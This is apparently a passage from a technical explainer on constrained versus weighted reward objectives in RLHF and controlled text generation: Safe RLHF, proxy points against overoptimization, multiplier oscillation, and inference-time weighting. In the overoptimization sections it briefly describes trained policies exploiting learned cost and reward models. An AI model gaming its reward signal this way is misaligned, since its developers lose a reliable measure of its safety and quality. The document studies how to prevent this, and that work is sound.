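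Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but they settled for limiting the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee a limit for every possible response. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Alpaca, in three rounds, collecting new responses and labels each time. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. The share of responses that labellers marked as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the constraint, because later rounds also added prompts that researchers had used to attack the model.

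To test the multiplier more directly, the team also trained models on the reward minus the cost times a fixed weight of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of the original Alpaca. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still improved the model less than the adaptive multiplier did.

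This is good evidence that the multiplier saves a developer from searching for a weight, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would do as well. In the ideal case, training with $\lambda$ fixed at its final value from the start would give the same policy. A better fixed weight might also lie in one of the large gaps between the seven weights, such as the one between 2 and 5. A changing weight may still help in real training, because it can penalize harm heavily early on and less later.

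Safe RLHF was still a standard test case in 2026, when *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used its objective and published scoring models to train a very small language model. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls Safe RLHF more complex and less stable than standard training on human feedback. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) objects to the memory and computation that Safe RLHF needs to train a reward model, a cost model and a policy.

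### Rare severe failures

A limit on the average cost lets very safe responses offset very dangerous ones. If 90% of responses have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of 15, the average is −3, which meets even the stricter limit in Safe RLHF.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) therefore constrains the whole distribution of costs. The trained policy should be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given cost. In the three-response example, this would limit full compliance to a third of responses, its share under the reference policy, instead of 66%. Because the limit depends on the reference policy, it is lenient when that policy often causes harm.

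Training estimates the average cost from a sample, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the model meets the limit with high probability. The guarantee covers only the average cost, so rare severe failures remain possible.

A simpler option is to constrain a pass-or-fail label instead of a score. The average is then the share of responses that fail, so a very safe response can't cancel out a dangerous one. If the developer in the example allowed at most 1% of responses to score below 3 on harmlessness, the optimal policy would give the partial answer 97% of the time.

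### Stopping before a reward misleads

A cost model is learned, so a policy can exploit its mistakes. The cost models in Safe RLHF classified between 85% and 96% of test responses correctly, depending on the round. A constraint gives some protection because training puts less weight on lowering the cost once the average is low enough, whereas it keeps trying to raise the reward however high it gets.

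In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) set a stopping point for each reward. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured the reply's overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. They averaged several other automatic measures of quality and variety as a substitute for human ratings.

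Training on either reward alone first raised quality and then lowered it. The reward level at this turning point is called the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the two proxy points found separately, and using that pair as targets gave better results.

They tried four ways of building the proxy points into training. One used fixed weights to penalise each reward's squared distance from its proxy point, and gave lower quality than the best methods. The table compares the three that used constraints:

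| What training maximises | Requirement for each reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the original model | At least its proxy point | High |
| Closeness to the original model | Exactly its proxy point | Slightly higher at the end |
| Weighted sum of the rewards | At most its proxy point | Lower, with unstable training |

When the requirement is an exact level, the multiplier can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down after it passes its target. Both methods that stayed close to the original model beat an ordinary weighted sum, even though that sum used the best weights from ten runs. Training with exact targets also remained more stable than the weighted sum in runs three times as long.

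The drawback is that the developer has to know what targets to set. Setting them 10% too low or too high reduced the final quality. Finding the right targets requires repeated measurements of true quality, which reward models are meant to replace. Moskovitz and colleagues made the targets easier to find with a search that adjusts them during a single run, but the search still needs those measurements. They also tested only two rewards, so it's unclear how hard the search would be with five or ten.

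### When the multiplier overshoots

In the worked example, the third update undid part of the second. Doubling $\alpha$ to 0.2 stops the process from settling. The multiplier jumps from 0.50 to 1.07, where the policy refuses 64% of the time, and then drops to 0.36, where the policy complies fully 99% of the time.

We can work out the limit on the step size. Raising $\lambda$ slightly changes the optimal policy's average $r_2$ by $\mathrm{Var}(r_2)/\beta$ times the increase. Near the solution, the updates therefore settle only if

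$$\frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(r_2)}{\beta} < 2.$$

The variance in the example is 19.5, so the step size $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.103. It has to be smaller if the KL penalty is weaker or the policy switches between extremes.

In real training, a policy takes time to respond to a new weight. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (Kumar, Malmi and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting cycle in a related setting. The multiplier is still large when the constraint is first satisfied, so it keeps influencing the search for several more steps. When it eventually reaches zero, the constraint has no effect on the search until the next violation, when the cycle starts again.

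Moskovitz and colleagues kept their multipliers within a fixed range by passing them through a smooth curve. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated their method with a learned reward model and found that the curve made the multipliers change too slowly, so they stayed high after the constraint held. That paper instead cut the multipliers off at −1 and 1. Any upper limit on a multiplier can also prevent the constraint from ever holding. In the three-response example, a limit of 0.5 would leave average harmlessness at 0.14.

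Another problem, as Moskovitz and colleagues note, is that the usual theoretical guarantee covers only the average of the policies and multipliers over training, while developers deploy the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* proves that the final policy converges under a modified update. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. This removes the oscillation, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

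### Weighted and constrained text energies

Researchers faced the same choice between weights and constraints when they began controlling a language model's output without retraining it. They gave each candidate text an energy made up of terms such as fluency, sentiment and closeness to a source, and searched for texts with low energy.

Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, added the terms with weights set by hand. One task was to reverse the sentiment of a review while changing as little as possible. They tried two settings:

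| Term with the larger weight | Target sentiment achieved | Words changed per review | Match with human rewrites (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.0% | 2.8 | 15.8 |
| Closeness to the original | 82.9% | 1.8 | 19.7 |

Neither setting is correct in general, and nothing in the weights themselves tells a user which result to expect.

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022) chose the weights in *COLD Decoding* by testing them on separate examples. The task was to write the missing middle sentence of a story. Removing any one of three terms from the energy raised the grammar rating from 4.17 to between 4.35 and 4.61 out of 5, but lowered overall coherence from 2.83 to between 2.69 and 2.80. These differences are small and come from 125 stories, but they fit the team's observation that competing terms sacrifice fluency. To fix this, the team allowed only words that were likely at that point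 under the language model, which in effect set a minimum for fluency instead of relying on a weight.

Kumar, Malmi and colleagues use explicit constraints, searching for the most probable text that keeps every other measure within its limit. In a translation example, each fixed weighting they tried improved only one of the two objectives.

These constraints apply to each text rather than to an average, but a multiplier alone would still produce a weighted sum. The method also includes a damping term to reduce oscillation. This term changes the gradient in the same way as a penalty of $\tfrac{d}{2}$ times the squared distance from the limit, where $d$ is the strength of the damping. The penalty isn't linear, so it can favour solutions that no weighted sum selects. In the three-response example, with a required harmlessness of 3 and $\lambda = 1$, full compliance and refusal each total 7 and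 the partial answer totals 5. With damping of $d = 1$, full compliance falls to 2.5 and refusal to −17.5, while the partial answer falls only to 4.5 and now scores highest.

The team tested the method on French film subtitles whose usual English translations were informal. The table shows how often a separate classifier judged the new translations formal.

| Constraints | Judged formal | Match with reference translations (BLEU) |
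|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 42.1 |
| Formality | 30% | 37.5 |
| Formality and similarity to the source | 23% | 39.8 |

The constraint required the team's own classifier to give each translation a more than 50% probability of being formal. The low figures mean that the search often failed to meet this constraint, or met it with text that the other classifier didn't label formal. In early runs, the search had exploited the constraints by quickly producing disfluent text that met them, so the team started with loose limits and tightened them gradually. The method was also slow, taking about 90 minutes for 1,200 sentences, compared with two to five minutes for ordinary decoding.

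*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) extended this approach from finding one text to sampling many. A user might require the predicted probability of toxicity to stay below 0.1. While a text meets this limit, the multiplier falls towards zero, leaving only the language model's energy. A fixed weight would keep changing texts that were already acceptable.

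### Solving for the weights

Sometimes the average really is what matters. A model that writes biographies might produce too few about women, and no single biography can be at fault for that. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, let the developer specify target averages for chosen features. They prove that the distribution closest to the original model that meets the targets has, to any desired accuracy, the form

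$$p(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(y)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ measures feature $i$. This is the optimal policy for a weighted sum of rewards, with $\beta$ absorbed into the weights. Here the weights come out of a calculation. The method samples texts from the original model, reweights them by the exponential factor, and adjusts each $\lambda_i$ until the reweighted averages match the targets.

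Their original model wrote about women in 7.4% of biographies, and the target was 50%. With a single yes-or-no feature, the weight is the required change in log odds:

$$\lambda = \log\frac{0.5}{0.5} - \log\frac{0.074}{0.926} \approx 2.5.$$

The weight defines the right target distribution, but a network (the policy, in Korbak and colleagues' terms) still has to learn it, and here it fell short. After training, only about 36% of the biographies were about women. When the team set targets for four professions at once, science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 32%, both short of their 40% targets. Business and sports came within two percentage points of their 10% targets.

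The method kept the text more varied than maximising a reward did. When the team asked for very positive text, a standard KL-penalised baseline wrote the same sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples.

### Weights chosen after training

Other methods let users set the balance when they use the model. In rewarded soups, a developer trains one copy of a model on each reward, all from the same starting point. The user then chooses a weight for each reward, and the system averages the copies' parameters in those proportions. This needs no further training, but averaging parameters doesn't in general produce the optimal policy for the weighted sum of rewards.

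Multi-objective decoding keeps the separately trained policies and combines their next-word probabilities as it writes. The weights can change with every request, but each policy has to run for every word. It can also start a response that the policies have no shared way to finish, as in the earlier "yes" and "no" example.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) chooses the weight from a required level without changing the base model. If we insert the optimal policy for a given $\lambda$ into the Lagrangian, only a function of $\lambda$ remains:

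$$D(\lambda) = \beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(y) + \lambda\,r_2(y)}{\beta}\Big) - \lambda\tau.$$

The slope of $D$ is the average of $r_2$ under that policy minus $\tau$. Minimising $D$ therefore finds the weight at which the constraint holds exactly, or zero if the constraint already holds without any weight. In the three-response example, this gives a weight of 0.91 with no training or oscillation, but the resulting policy is the same as before and gives the partial answer only 6% of the time.
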